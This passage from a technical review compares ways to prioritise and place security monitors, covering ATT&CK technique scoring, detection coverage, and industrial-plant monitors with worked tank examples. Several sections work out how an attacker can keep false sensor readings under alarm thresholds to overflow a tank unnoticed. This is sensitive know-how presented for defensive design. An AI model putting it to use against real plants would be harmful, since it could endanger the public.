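Each t is the age of one sighting in days. A sighting keeps its full weight of 1 for F days, loses weight over the next D days, and then stays at a minimum weight, m. If the decline follows a straight line, the weight during those D days is

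w(t) = 1 − (1 − m) × (t − F) ÷ D.

The analyst chooses F, D and m. A short decline suits a company that cares mostly about current attacks, while with a long one, older techniques still count.

The Center then scales the scores to between 0 and 1 by dividing each one by the score at a chosen percentile and setting any result above 1 to 1. Dividing by the highest score would leave nearly all the others close to zero, because a few techniques account for most sightings.

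Microsoft, a partner in the project, reports that the data contained 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques from April 2019 to July 2021. With the cutoff at the 90th percentile, the Center's example, about 18 of those techniques would get the maximum score, so prevalence would do little to separate the candidates for the top ten.

### Why one monitor can cover many attack paths

A choke point is a technique where many attack paths meet. The Center's example is process injection, in which an attacker runs malicious code inside another running program. Many other techniques can lead to it or follow it.

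Suppose 16 techniques can come immediately before process injection and 12 immediately after. If every combination is possible, there are 16 × 12 = 192 three-step paths through it. One monitor for process injection covers all 192, whereas monitoring the next step instead would take 12 monitors. The spacecraft scores rated each technique separately, so they couldn't reflect this advantage.

The choke point score uses the number of techniques before, b, and after, a:

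choke point = w_b × u(b) + w_a × u(a).

The weights w_b and w_a add up to 1. The function u converts a count to a scale from 0 to 1:

u(x) = (x − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit).

Counts below the lower limit score 0, and counts above the upper limit score 1.

Adding the two counts only roughly reflects the number of paths. With equal weights and the same limits on both sides, a technique with 10 techniques before it and 10 after scores the same as one with 19 before and 1 after, although the first lies on up to 100 three-step paths and the second on up to 19.

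The scale also favours precursors over effects. The Center assumes that nothing follows techniques that cause the final damage, such as defacing a website. With equal weights, these techniques can get at most half the maximum choke point score, no matter how many attacks end with them.

Analysts produced the counts by reading threat reports and judging what came before and after each technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls this method highly subjective, and its *Understanding the Spreadsheet* explains how users can substitute their own counts. The counts also don't show whether an attacker could skip a technique and still reach the later ones. If most of the 16 earlier techniques can also lead to the 12 later ones without process injection, an attacker who expects process injection to be monitored can avoid it with little effort.

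### Counting known defences

Actionability combines the number of public detection rules for a technique, d, with the number of security controls that mitigate it, m:

actionability = w_d × u(d) + w_m × u(m).

The detection rules come from four public collections, and the controls come from two standard lists, by NIST and the Center for Internet Security. The counts are capped at 100 rules and 55 controls because the collections contain duplicates and because another rule adds little once there are many.

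The analyst also decides how many detections one mitigation is worth. If it is worth two, then w_m ÷ 55 must be twice w_d ÷ 100. Since the weights add up to 1, w_d is about 0.48 and w_m about 0.52, and the formula simplifies to

actionability = (d + 2m) ÷ 210.

This ranking gives a technique higher priority when mitigations are available, which can mislead someone choosing monitors. A company that has already installed those mitigations has less need for a monitor. Farrell and colleagues, for example, dropped several threats to vehicle messages because digital signatures already dealt with them. A designer of monitors should probably score detections alone and consider mitigations separately.

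### Process injection and rootkits, scored by hand

The following example compares process injection with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. The Center found no detections or mitigations for rootkits in the collections it used. All the other counts in the example are invented.

Sightings keep their full weight for 100 days, then decline over 400 days to a minimum of 0.2. The 90th percentile for prevalence is 1,000. The choke point limits are 0 and 20 and the weights are equal, so the formula becomes (b + a) ÷ 40.

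| | Process injection | Rootkit |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings 50 days old, weight 1 | 500 | 40 |
| Sightings 300 days old, weight 0.6 | 400 | 50 |
| Sightings 600 days old, weight 0.2 | 300 | 50 |
| **Prevalence** | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80 | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08 |
| Techniques before and after | 16 and 12 | 6 and 4 |
| **Choke point** | 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |
| Detections and mitigations | 65 and 20 | 0 and 0 |
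| **Actionability** | 105 ÷ 210 = 0.50 | 0 |
| **Average of the three** | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The Center combines the components into one overall score. The simplest way to do this is a plain average, but an average can give a high score to a technique that nobody can detect. A technique with the maximum prevalence and choke point scores but an actionability of zero would also get 0.67. The budget formula for the delivery robot is more appropriate for deciding which monitor to build, because it gives a monitor no value if its chance of detection is zero.

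The Center argues that rootkits deserve their low score because finding them takes disproportionate effort, which defenders could spend on techniques that are just as dangerous and easier to detect. It acknowledges that some organizations still need to defend against them. SPARTA's experts, who didn't score detectability, gave rootkits 24 out of 25 for the most critical spacecraft.

Unlike the Center, *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) favors techniques that are hard to detect. It gives a technique top priority if at least ten entities in its data have used it, or at least six if ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting it. This makes sense for a team deciding where to develop new detection methods or strengthen prevention, while the Center's approach is better for a team that wants to install existing rules soon.

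### Sightings depend on detection

A technique that is easier to detect produces more sightings for the same amount of use. Suppose attackers use two techniques 1,000 times each, and security products detect 60% of the uses of one and 5% of the uses of the other. The data will contain 600 sightings of the first and 50 of the second, so the first will look 12 times as common.

Dividing each technique's count by its chance of detection would correct the bias toward easily detected techniques, but nobody knows that chance for attacks that go unnoticed. If a technique is detected often because it has many public rules, those rules also raise its actionability score. Detectability matters when choosing monitors, but counting it twice can rank a common, poorly detected technique too low.

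The Center acknowledges that it can't tell whether more sightings mean more attacks or better detection. Its data also came from a limited number of contributors, whose customers and sensors may not be typical.

A later set of over a million events, covering 26 months, has the same problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says that software labelled most of these events and nobody checked them by hand, so they may include many false alarms. Even careful analysts can label the same event differently. If an intruder uses a stolen account to run a script, one analyst may record the use of the script and another the use of the account.

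Other sources have large gaps too. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023 and found that 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Attackers may rarely use these techniques, or defenders may often miss them. Cyentia also found that firms that manage security or investigate incidents reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated data or public reports, which suggests that limited visibility causes at least some of the gaps.

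The security company Red Canary reports that a few techniques account for a disproportionate share of its detections, and that unexpected ones rarely enter its top ten. This could mean that attackers' habits are stable, which would make old data useful for choosing monitors. But Red Canary counts threats that its own detection rules and other security signals helped find, so the list's stability could also be partly due to rules that change little.

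### What the score leaves out

None of the three components measures how much damage a technique does. Two techniques with the same counts get the same score even if one lets an intruder read a list of users and the other lets them erase every backup. Microsoft named "Damage Impact" as a measure still to be developed.

The project partly avoided this problem with a separate top ten for ransomware. Microsoft and the other partners studied 22 ransomware attacks from the previous three years. These attacks all involved the same general kind of harm, so the list could focus on how attackers cause it. Cardoso and colleagues similarly began their rover's tree with a particular harm, radiation damage.

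However, 22 attacks is a small sample. If a technique appeared in 11 of 22 randomly chosen attacks, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The partners chose prevalent attacks instead of sampling at random, so the uncertainty may be greater.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that a technique's frequency can be a poor guide to its consequences. The study covered 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 69% had used the company's models to develop attack tools and other capabilities, and only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network). But the accounts that used them for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

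This risk score includes actual or potential impact and reflects what users asked the models to do, so the difference may come partly from how the researchers built it. Even so, a victim's monitors may detect lateral movement, but they can't detect an attacker writing malicious software on another computer. Writing malicious software is therefore a worse target for a monitor, even though it is more common.

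The formula also omits false alarms. Cyentia's three most frequent techniques include looking up accounts and running scripts, which administrators do routinely. Suppose account lookups occur on 90% of days with an intrusion and 30% of days without one. A lookup then only triples the odds of an intrusion. If intruders clear the event logs on 20% of days with an intrusion, and administrators do so on 0.1% of other days, a cleared log multiplies the odds by 200. The rarer technique is much stronger evidence, although a monitor for it would miss most intrusions.

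### A revised method

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has labelled its original project, *Top ATT&CK Techniques V1*, an old version. The Center's 2026 roadmap describes an update that measures each technique's prevalence using security companies' public threat reports. It assesses actionability using the mitigations in the Center's database and ATT&CK's detection strategies, which replaced the catalogue's older detection notes in 2025. Organizations adapt the results to their own threats and defences instead of receiving a fixed list.

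Public reports are easier to inspect than confidential sightings, but Cyentia's results suggest that the reports omit many techniques. The renewal's description doesn't mention a damage score.

The renewed method's score will also have to reflect how well each detection strategy works, because counting strategies would hardly distinguish one technique from another. ATT&CK now has 703 detection strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques in company systems, or almost exactly one each on average.

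### What "coverage" measures

Many companies judge their monitoring by coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which they have at least one detection rule. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue. Counting only the rules that vendors rated high-risk reduced coverage to 25% for one product and 26% for another. The third didn't publish risk scores.

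A technique can count as covered even if a rule detects only one way of carrying it out. For example, one rule for log clearing looks for the Windows program wevtutil running with a command to clear a log, so it would miss an intruder who used a different program. A large number of rules can also be misleading. One product had 142 rules for a single technique, which might mean that defenders understand it well or that attackers have many ways to carry it out. The actionability score is based on the first interpretation.

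None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Virkud and colleagues studied ATT&CK's descriptions to find out why. These were the most common reasons, and some techniques had more than one:

| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques |
|---|---|
| The known detection methods work poorly | 21 |
| The attack targets systems other than the monitored computers | 13 |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 |
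| ATT&CK's detection advice is too vague | 9 |
| The activity takes place on someone else's systems, such as social media | 8 |

This list is useful to any team with unmonitored threats, because different reasons for not monitoring a threat call for different remedies. A customer can write rules for its own applications, but no rule on its computers will detect an attacker reading employees' social media pages. Virkud and colleagues warn that trying to cover everything could lower the quality of the rules. Buying several products helps, but all three together still covered only 138 techniques, or 72%.

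The vendors also applied ATT&CK's labels inconsistently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that appeared in the rules of at least two products. The vendors often assigned different techniques to the same threat, and the researchers considered many of these labels equally valid. Two products can therefore detect the same attack and report different coverage.

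*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analysed tests in which MITRE's staff imitate known attackers to see what security products detect. Products' visibility into the same technique varied greatly between tests. The study concluded that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage because attackers can carry it out in very different ways. The Center plans to work on defining what coverage should mean, including the logs and context that defenders need.

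### How hard a detection is to evade

A detection rule that works today may stop working once attackers learn about it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) grades detections by how hard they are to evade. It builds on David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, the idea that attackers can easily replace things like a file or an internet address but find it much harder to change how they work.

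The method has five levels. The examples in the last column are invented and show ways to detect someone clearing an event log:

| Level | What the detection relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that changes easily | The digital fingerprint of one malicious file |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | An unusual option in the attacker's log-wiping program |
| 3 | A tool already on the system | Wevtutil running with a command to clear a log |
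| 4 | Something common to some ways of carrying out the technique | A call to the Windows function that clears logs |
| 5 | Something common to every way of carrying it out | A sudden loss of stored log records |

An attacker can evade the level 1 rule by changing a single byte of the file, but could evade the level 5 rule only by leaving the log records in place. The level 5 rule in this example detects an effect, as the insulin pump's monitor did.

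A second grade describes where the monitor gets its data. On a computer, the data can come from an application, from ordinary programs' interactions with the operating system, or from the kernel, the system's core. For network traffic, the grade depends on whether the monitor has access to the contents of messages or only their headers. A monitor that tracks calls to the Windows log-clearing function can miss a program that bypasses the function and communicates directly with the kernel.

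These grades could improve the budget formula's estimate of how likely each rule is to detect an attack. Suppose two rules each catch 60% of current attacks, but attackers can evade one in an afternoon and the other only by abandoning the technique. The second rule will probably prevent more harm over a year, even if it costs more to build.

A rule that is hard to evade can still raise many false alarms. For example, a rule that detects missing log records can also fire when a log is full and Windows overwrites the oldest ones. Version 3 of Summiting the Pyramid therefore added ways to use context and combinations of techniques to distinguish malicious from innocent activity.

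Collecting every log is expensive, so companies also have to choose which ones to collect. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham, 2026) describes how the Center scores log sources on six qualities. Three depend on the source itself: how much detail it provides, how much data it generates and how quickly it reports events. The other three depend on the technique: how hard the detection is to evade, how many versions of the technique it can reveal and how much the source helps to determine intent. The Center measures cost separately because it varies between companies.

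Cunningham reports that the companies in the project tested and validated the scoring, but gives no detection or false alarm rates. He asks defenders to try the method on one or two techniques and record how their false alarms, workload and missed detections change. Defenders would also need to stage attacks to measure missed detections.

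## Industrial plants: choosing monitors without a list of likely attacks

Waterworks, power stations and factories depend on industrial control systems, in which controllers read sensors and automatically adjust pumps, valves and generators. Plant operators have records of far fewer attacks than company security teams do, but they know much more precisely how their systems should behave, because water levels and voltages obey physical laws.

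Designers can choose monitors in two ways without knowing how likely each attack is. They can check the plant against a specification or a physical law and treat every departure as a possible attack. Or they can assume an attacker who knows the whole plant, and put monitors where they most limit the damage this attacker can do unnoticed. Both approaches need an accurate model of the plant, and neither shows whether attacks are common enough to justify the cost, so some researchers still include attack probabilities in the calculation.

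### Any departure counts

Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe (2016), in *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software*, sort security monitors by where their rules come from and what they compare the system with:

| | Compares with bad behaviour | Compares with good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from data** | Recognizes variants of past attacks, but raises false alarms and explains little | Can detect new attacks, but raises many false alarms |
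| **Written as a model** | Identifies the attack, but misses any attack without a model | Detects any departure and locates it, but needs design information and can slow the system |

The rule that looks for wevtutil clearing a log belongs in the bottom left cell, and SpaceCOP's neural networks belong in the top right. Khan and colleagues built a monitor that belongs in the bottom right. The designer divides a program into components and specifies what must be true before each one runs, while it runs and after it finishes. The monitor checks a component's inputs when it starts and its results when it finishes, and raises an alarm at any event the specification does not allow.

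Their example is a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a target level. It calculates the error, which is the difference between the target and the measured level, and adds up three terms based on it. One term depends on how fast the error is changing, and the specification requires

output = K_d × (new error − old error) ÷ time step,

where K_d is a fixed setting. Suppose K_d is 2 and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.07 metres in one second. The output must then be 2 × (−0.03) ÷ 1 = −0.06. If an attacker overwrites K_d with 20, the controller computes −0.6 and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs its own copy of K_d, because a check that used the overwritten value would pass.

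### What "sound and complete" guarantees

Khan and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound, meaning that every alarm reflects a real difference between the program and its specification, and complete, meaning that every such difference raises an alarm. Soundness would remove the false alarms that Axelsson worried about. The proof assumes that the program meets its specification when nobody interferes, that it starts in a safe state, and that the specification describes its environment correctly. They work through the central case by hand and leave a computer-checked proof to future work.

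The guarantee covers departures from the specification, whatever their cause, so a failing memory chip can raise the same alarm as an intruder. More seriously, an attack that the specification permits raises no alarm. The published specification also requires the output above to be a number. If the designer had written only that condition, the tampered value of −0.6 would pass, and the monitor would still be sound and complete. Khan and colleagues warn that weak conditions like this may let undesired behaviour through.

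A false sensor reading is harder to catch because the controller responds correctly to a wrong value. Khan and colleagues therefore add a model of the physical tank to the specification. But real sensors are noisy, so the designer has to allow some difference between the model and the measurements, and an attack that stays within this tolerance does not violate the specification.

Designers of old plants may also lack the documents for a full specification. The method lets them specify only part of the system, or describe it in less detail, which reduces the monitor's workload but leaves more to diagnose after an alarm. When the monitor raises an alarm, the surrounding system suspends the program. The plant would then need a safe fallback, because a pump that keeps running without its controller could flood the tank.

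### Why not match known attacks?

Khan, Serpanos, Shrobe and Pinzger gave the insulin pump its two-stage monitor because they expected comparing the program with about 600 catalogued attacks to take too long. In *Runtime Protection of Real-Time Critical Control Applications Against Known Threats*, they sort attacks into three classes: those that change the program's instructions or internal data, those that falsify its inputs, and those that misuse the network. The quick check for a class uses only the state before and after a computation, while the slower analysis follows every step in between.

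The published measurements don't establish that 600 comparisons would be too slow. The slow analysis took about 12 microseconds longer than the quick check, assuming the paper gives this figure in seconds. Six hundred such analyses would add about 7 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond control cycle. A small embedded processor could easily be 20 times slower than the laptop in the test, so 600 comparisons may well be too slow in practice. A better reason to check the specification is that a catalogue contains only known attacks.

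### A water balance with numbers

Physical laws can supply part of the specification. Consider an invented tank with a floor area of 4 square metres and flow meters on its inlet and outlet. Because water doesn't appear or vanish,

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area.

If 60 litres a minute flow into the tank and 20 flow out, it gains 200 litres, or 0.2 cubic metres, in five minutes. The tank's base is 4 square metres, so the level must rise by 5 centimetres. An invariant is a property that must always hold. Here, the invariant could be that the change measured at each five-minute check is within 2 centimetres of the calculated change.

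Attacks on water levels are a standard test case. *XPhysICS* (Park, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Secure Water Treatment testbed in which a false low reading made a tank overflow. Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading in the invented tank while the pump adds water as above. The calculated rise is 5 centimetres but the measured rise is zero, so the monitor raises an alarm at the next check.

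A patient attacker can overflow the tank without violating the invariant. They lower the reading by another 1.9 centimetres every five minutes, and the controller adds water to keep the reported level steady. Over each interval, the meters imply a rise of 1.9 centimetres and the sensor reports none. This difference is within the tolerance. If the tank has 50 centimetres of free space, it overflows after about 2 hours and 12 minutes without an alarm.

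Adding up the differences slows this attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several detectors that work this way, including CUSUM (cumulative sum). At each check, CUSUM adds the latest difference to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the total to zero if it would go negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

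With an allowance of 0.5 centimetres and a threshold of 4, the attack above raises the total to 1.4, 2.8 and then 4.2, so the alarm comes after 15 minutes. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to slow the attack so much that the overflow takes about 7 hours and 40 minutes. The allowance also prevents false alarms from small meter errors. An inlet meter that reads 1% too high causes an error of only 0.075 centimetres per check, but without the allowance these errors would add up and trigger a false alarm within five hours.

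No threshold helps if the attacker controls the level sensor and both flow meters, because they can report values that balance perfectly. The designer needs at least one measurement that the attacker can't change, such as a separate float switch near the top of the tank.

### Planning for the worst attacker

The other approach starts from attackers who stay just below the threshold. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2026), in *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks*, model a plant as a network of nodes, such as connected tanks, that send each other their values. The attacker knows the plant, the monitors and the thresholds, and adds false data to the messages from some nodes to do as much damage as possible without raising an alarm.

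Let xᵢ(t) be how far node i is from its normal value at time t, and let wᵢ be a weight that shows how much this matters. For a set of monitors M and a set of attacked nodes A, the worst undetected damage is

Q(M, A) = the largest possible Σ wᵢ² ∫ xᵢ(t)² dt,

provided that ∫ xₘ(t)² dt ≤ δₘ² for every monitor m in M.

Here δₘ sets the alarm threshold of monitor m. The formulation can also limit the total energy of the false signals. The defender can place at most β monitors and chooses the set M that minimizes the largest Q(M, A) over every possible set A of α attacked nodes, regardless of how likely each attack is.

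### Three tanks and one monitor

A small invented network shows how this works. Three tanks stand in a row, and each moves towards the levels that its neighbours report. Only tank 1 also has a regulator that pulls it back to normal:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₂)

dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃

Suppose an attacker adds a constant s to the level that tank 1 reports. Tank 2 receives this message, so s enters the second equation. Once the levels settle, all three rates are zero, which gives x₁ = s, x₂ = 2s and x₃ = 2s. With all weights equal to 1, the damage is proportional to 1² + 2² + 2² = 9. False messages from tank 3 have the same effect. False messages from tank 2 reach both neighbours and shift the levels by 2s, 3s and 4s, so the damage is proportional to 29.

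The attacker increases s until the monitored tank reaches its threshold. If every threshold is 1, the damage is the sum of the squares divided by the square for the monitored tank. For false messages from tank 2 and a monitor on tank 3, the damage is 29 ÷ 4² ≈ 1.81.

| Monitored tank | Damage through messages from tank 1 or 3 | Damage through messages from tank 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7.25 | 9.00 |
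| 2 | 2.25 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.81 | 2.25 |

The best place for the monitor is tank 3, where the disturbance is always at least as large as in the other tanks. Tank 1 is the worst place because its regulator hides most of the disturbance.

The shifts of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 3, 4 are a form of Katz centrality, which measures how strongly a node influences others through direct and indirect links. Nguyen and colleagues use them to keep the calculation small. For a network of 200 nodes with 20 attacked and 20 monitored, the full calculation has more than 20,000 unknowns, while the centrality version has 40.

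The simpler calculation considers only slow attacks, so its result can be too low. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it is exact if the total damage possible without monitors stays below a certain limit. But below that limit, no node can deviate enough to reach any alarm threshold, so the choice of monitors makes no difference. For cases where the choice does matter, the evidence comes from simulations of random networks with 100 to 200 nodes. The simpler calculation's result typically equaled an upper bound, but at some network sizes the bound was at least 29% higher for a quarter of the networks.

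They also tested a quick method that scores each node by how well it reveals the most damaging combinations of false signals. On 100 random networks of 20 nodes and 100 of 30, the monitors it chose typically let through about as much damage as the best possible set, but the method usually used one more monitor than the budget allowed. Real plants have more regular layouts than random networks, so these results may not apply to them.

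### When false signals cancel out

The method requires at least as many monitors as attacked nodes. In the three-tank example, suppose the attacker adds 2 to the messages from tank 1 and subtracts 1 from those of tank 2. The combined effect on the three tanks is 2 × (1, 2, 2) − (2, 3, 4) = (0, 1, 0). Tanks 1 and 3 don't change, so if the only monitor is on one of them, the attacker can raise tank 2 without limit.

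In the researchers' model, attackers can only add to values, so their effects can't cancel in this way. The requirement still makes sense, because real attackers can lower readings too. But it is demanding, because someone has to decide how many nodes an attacker could control at once, and that number largely determines how many monitors are needed.

### What a lower threshold costs

Anand and colleagues describe the basic trade-off: lowering the threshold limits undetected damage but causes more false alarms. Suppose the monitor on tank 3 checks one reading a minute, and ordinary noise in the readings follows a normal distribution. The worst undetected damage is 2.25 times the square of the threshold:

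| Threshold, in standard deviations of the noise | False alarms | Worst undetected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 a day | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4 a day | 20.3 |
| 4 | 1 every 11 days | 36.0 |

Doubling the threshold from 2 to 4 nearly eliminates false alarms but allows four times the damage. Moving the monitor from tank 1 to tank 3 also changes the damage by a factor of four but doesn't affect false alarms, so it makes sense to choose the position before tuning the threshold.

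Anand and colleagues give an example of a badly placed monitor in a system of seven water tanks. The operator measures tank 1 but wants to keep tank 6 at the right level. An attacker falsifies the commands to the pump, which sends 10% of its water to tank 1 and 90% to tank 2, and tank 2 feeds tank 6. Because tank 1 receives only a tenth of the disturbance, the attack causes a large error in tank 6 without raising an alarm.

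### Worst cases that may never happen

Anand and colleagues say it is far from realistic to assume that an attacker knows every detail of a plant, though the assumption is useful for studying worst cases. They review alternatives that reflect what the attacker doesn't know by calculating the damage for a range of plausible versions of the plant. A designer can then use the average damage, or the average over the worst few percent of cases, instead of the maximum.

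These measures leave out the chance that anyone attacks. Suppose one monitor would prevent a $10 million loss that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and another would prevent a $50,000 loss that has a 1 in 10 chance. The first saves $1,000 a year on average and the second saves $5,000. A planner who considers only the worst case would choose the first. This may be right if the attack would kill people or destroy the company, but it is a poor general rule for spending a limited budget.

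A plant's structure can provide a rough substitute for the likelihood of an attack. In a standard model of a power network, Anand and colleagues count the components an attacker must control to attack each of five generators without leaving a trace in the measurements. The counts range from 2 to 6, and Anand and colleagues rate the attack that needs only 2 components as the most likely. Like the feasibility ratings for cars, these counts measure the effort an attack takes but not the attacker's motive.

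### Six devices with attack probabilities

Pădurean, Genge and Bolboacă (2026), in *Resource-Aware Layered Intrusion Detection Allocation Model*, keep likelihood in the calculation. They decide how deeply to inspect each device's network traffic. Each level of inspection includes the ones before it:

| Level | Traffic inspected | Share of attacks detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local network (Ethernet) | 20% | 1 |
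| 2 | Plus internet addressing | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | Plus connections | 80% | 4 |
| 4 | Plus application data | 95% | 7 |

Their integer program, an optimization whose choices are whole numbers, gives every device one level so as to maximize

Σ importance × attack probability × share detected,

while keeping the total cost within the budget. This is the delivery robot's budget formula with importance in place of consequence. Critical devices must have at least level 2, and simple devices may have an upper limit.

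The example has six devices. Devices 2, 3 and 4 are critical, and device 2 can't go above level 3. Solving the program with the published numbers gives these levels:

| | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 | Device 5 | Device 6 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | |
| Attack probability | 0.998 | 0.579 | 0.045 | 0.517 | 0.682 | 0.71 | |
| **Budget 10** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.8 |
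| **Budget 15** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12.7 |
| **Budget 20** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15.1 |
| **Budget 25** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16.4 |
| **Budget 30** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17.5 |
| **Budget 40** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18.0 |

A budget of 5 has no solution, because the minimum levels alone require 9. A budget of 20 achieves 84% of the highest possible score, so the next 20 units add little. Device 1 is almost certain to face an attack, but it stays at level 1 for budgets up to 25 because it matters little.

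Pădurean and colleagues give no source for the probabilities and leave uncertainty to future work. If device 3's probability were 0.42 instead of 0.045, the best plan for a budget of 20 would lower device 5 to level 3 and raise devices 1 and 3 by one level each. The attacker's choice of target may also depend on the plan, as Brown and Cox objected.

Planning for the worst case gives a different answer with the same data. If a device's possible loss is its importance times the share of attacks that go undetected, the largest loss in the plan for a budget of 20 is 2.5 (5 × 0.5), at device 3. Moving device 5 down to level 3 and devices 1 and 3 up one level each reduces the largest loss to 2.0, at device 4. If the published probabilities are right, this lowers the total score by only about 4%. That reduction seems worth accepting for a 20% smaller worst-case loss when nobody knows where the probabilities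 came from, and comparing the two plans takes little extra work.

### Matching detectors to current threats

Operators could also update their estimates as attacks occur elsewhere. Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, propose that plants share reports of the techniques attackers are using, then look up which detector works best against them. Nobody has built the complete system, but the researchers tested four detectors on recorded attacks against a water distribution testbed. They labelled three attack scenarios with six ATT&CK techniques. The scores below measure how well each detector found the attacks, from 0 to 1:

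| Attack technique | Packet timing | Kitsune (many network features) | One-class SVM (physical process) | GeCo (physical process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| False reporting messages | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Manipulation of view | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Adversary in the middle | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denial of control | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
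| Loss of view | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| **All attacks** | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

GeCo, which learns relationships between physical measurements, is best overall, but the packet-timing detector is much better at finding denial of service. Switching to it is still risky. If a plant faces only denial of service and loss of view, the packet-timing detector finds more attacks than GeCo only when over two thirds of the attacks are denial of service. The scores are also uncertain because they come from three scenarios on one testbed, and they don't count false alarms.

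An attack that works on one plant may not be possible at another. Park and colleagues built a tool that compares a documented attack with a description of the target plant. It checks, for example, whether the plant has components with the same roles and whether the necessary signals are available. The tool matched the overflow attack from the Secure Water Treatment testbed to a tank-level signal at a different plant, so the attack is structurally plausible there, but nobody carried it out.

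### Running several detectors together

Running all the detectors avoids the choice, but someone then has to combine their alerts. In the water distribution test, the two network detectors raised persistent alerts during denial of service, but the two process detectors did not reliably do so. Requiring three of the four to agree would therefore miss many of these attacks. If any single alert were enough, operators would get the false alarms of all four. The poster suggests a vote that gives more weight to detectors suited to current threats.

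Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, add that each detector needs its own training data and tuning, and that separate detectors can miss attacks that are visible only when network and process data are combined. They tried to build one model of both, and their first version detected attacks on both about as well as existing detectors that cover only one. But the model had to sort continuous measurements, such as water levels, into categories, and the best way to do this depended on how they measured success. One method was 77% accurate because most of the data was normal, but it detected almost none of the attack data.

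They also tried a large language model, which needed no manual tuning. Using it to monitor the whole Secure Water Treatment process took more memory than their 96-gigabyte computing node had. When they gave the model one part of the process at a time, it raised almost constant alerts for every part except one.

Changes in the plant can also make a detector's training data obsolete. In a simulated control system, the gaps between packets had a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds on one wired link and 0.67 milliseconds on a disturbed wireless link. A timing detector that flagged any gap more than three wired standard deviations from the average would flag about 93% of normal packets on the disturbed link, assuming normally distributed gaps.

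### Does it matter where the detector runs?

A network can analyse its data on each device, at a local gateway or in a distant data centre. Aljumaily, Abd and Alseelawi (2026), in *Observability, Not Placement*, compared these options in a simulated city with up to 200 traffic, light and energy sensors. They used the same type of model at the gateway and in the data centre, and a simpler one on the devices. After fixing the design, they tested it on ten new simulation runs for each of three city layouts. In the largest layout, the detectors flagged these shares of the ten-second periods in which a device was under attack:

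| Attack | On the device | At the gateway | In the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False data | 0% | 32% | 29% |
| Spoofing | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 15% | 16% |

Moving the detector from the gateway to the data centre hardly changed what it found, but increased the typical delay before the first alert from 11 to 33 seconds, mostly because the data centre processed readings in batches. It also used 827 times as much network traffic. A combined version, which made decisions at the gateway using some longer-term data from the centre, cut false alarms from 54 an hour to 6. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, this reduces the staff needed on every shift from four or five full-time analysts to half of one analyst's time.

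Detection depended much more on how clearly an attack showed in the data. Neighbouring light and energy sensors measure nearly the same thing, so the gateway detected false data from them in 43% to 84% of periods, depending on the size of the change. Traffic counts vary a lot even without an attack, and the gateway detected false counts in at most 1% of periods. In an earlier version of the simulation, the detectors caught 99% of spoofing, but only because the attacker left obvious duplicates. When the attacker instead jammed the real device and continued its message numbers, detection fell to about 20%.

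These results are consistent with the three-tank example, where the monitor's position mattered a great deal, because moving a monitor from tank 1 to tank 3 changes what it measures, while moving the analysis from a gateway to a data centre mostly doesn't. The simulation models a city rather than a plant. Its attackers also don't adapt to the detectors, so real attackers could be harder to find.

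Aljumaily and colleagues recommend changing the system so that attacks leave evidence. To detect replayed sensor readings, the controller can add a small secret pattern to its commands, such as a slight dimming of the street lights, and check that the pattern appears in the readings. Old readings won't contain the current pattern. A plant could do the same with small changes in pump speed, if the process tolerates them.

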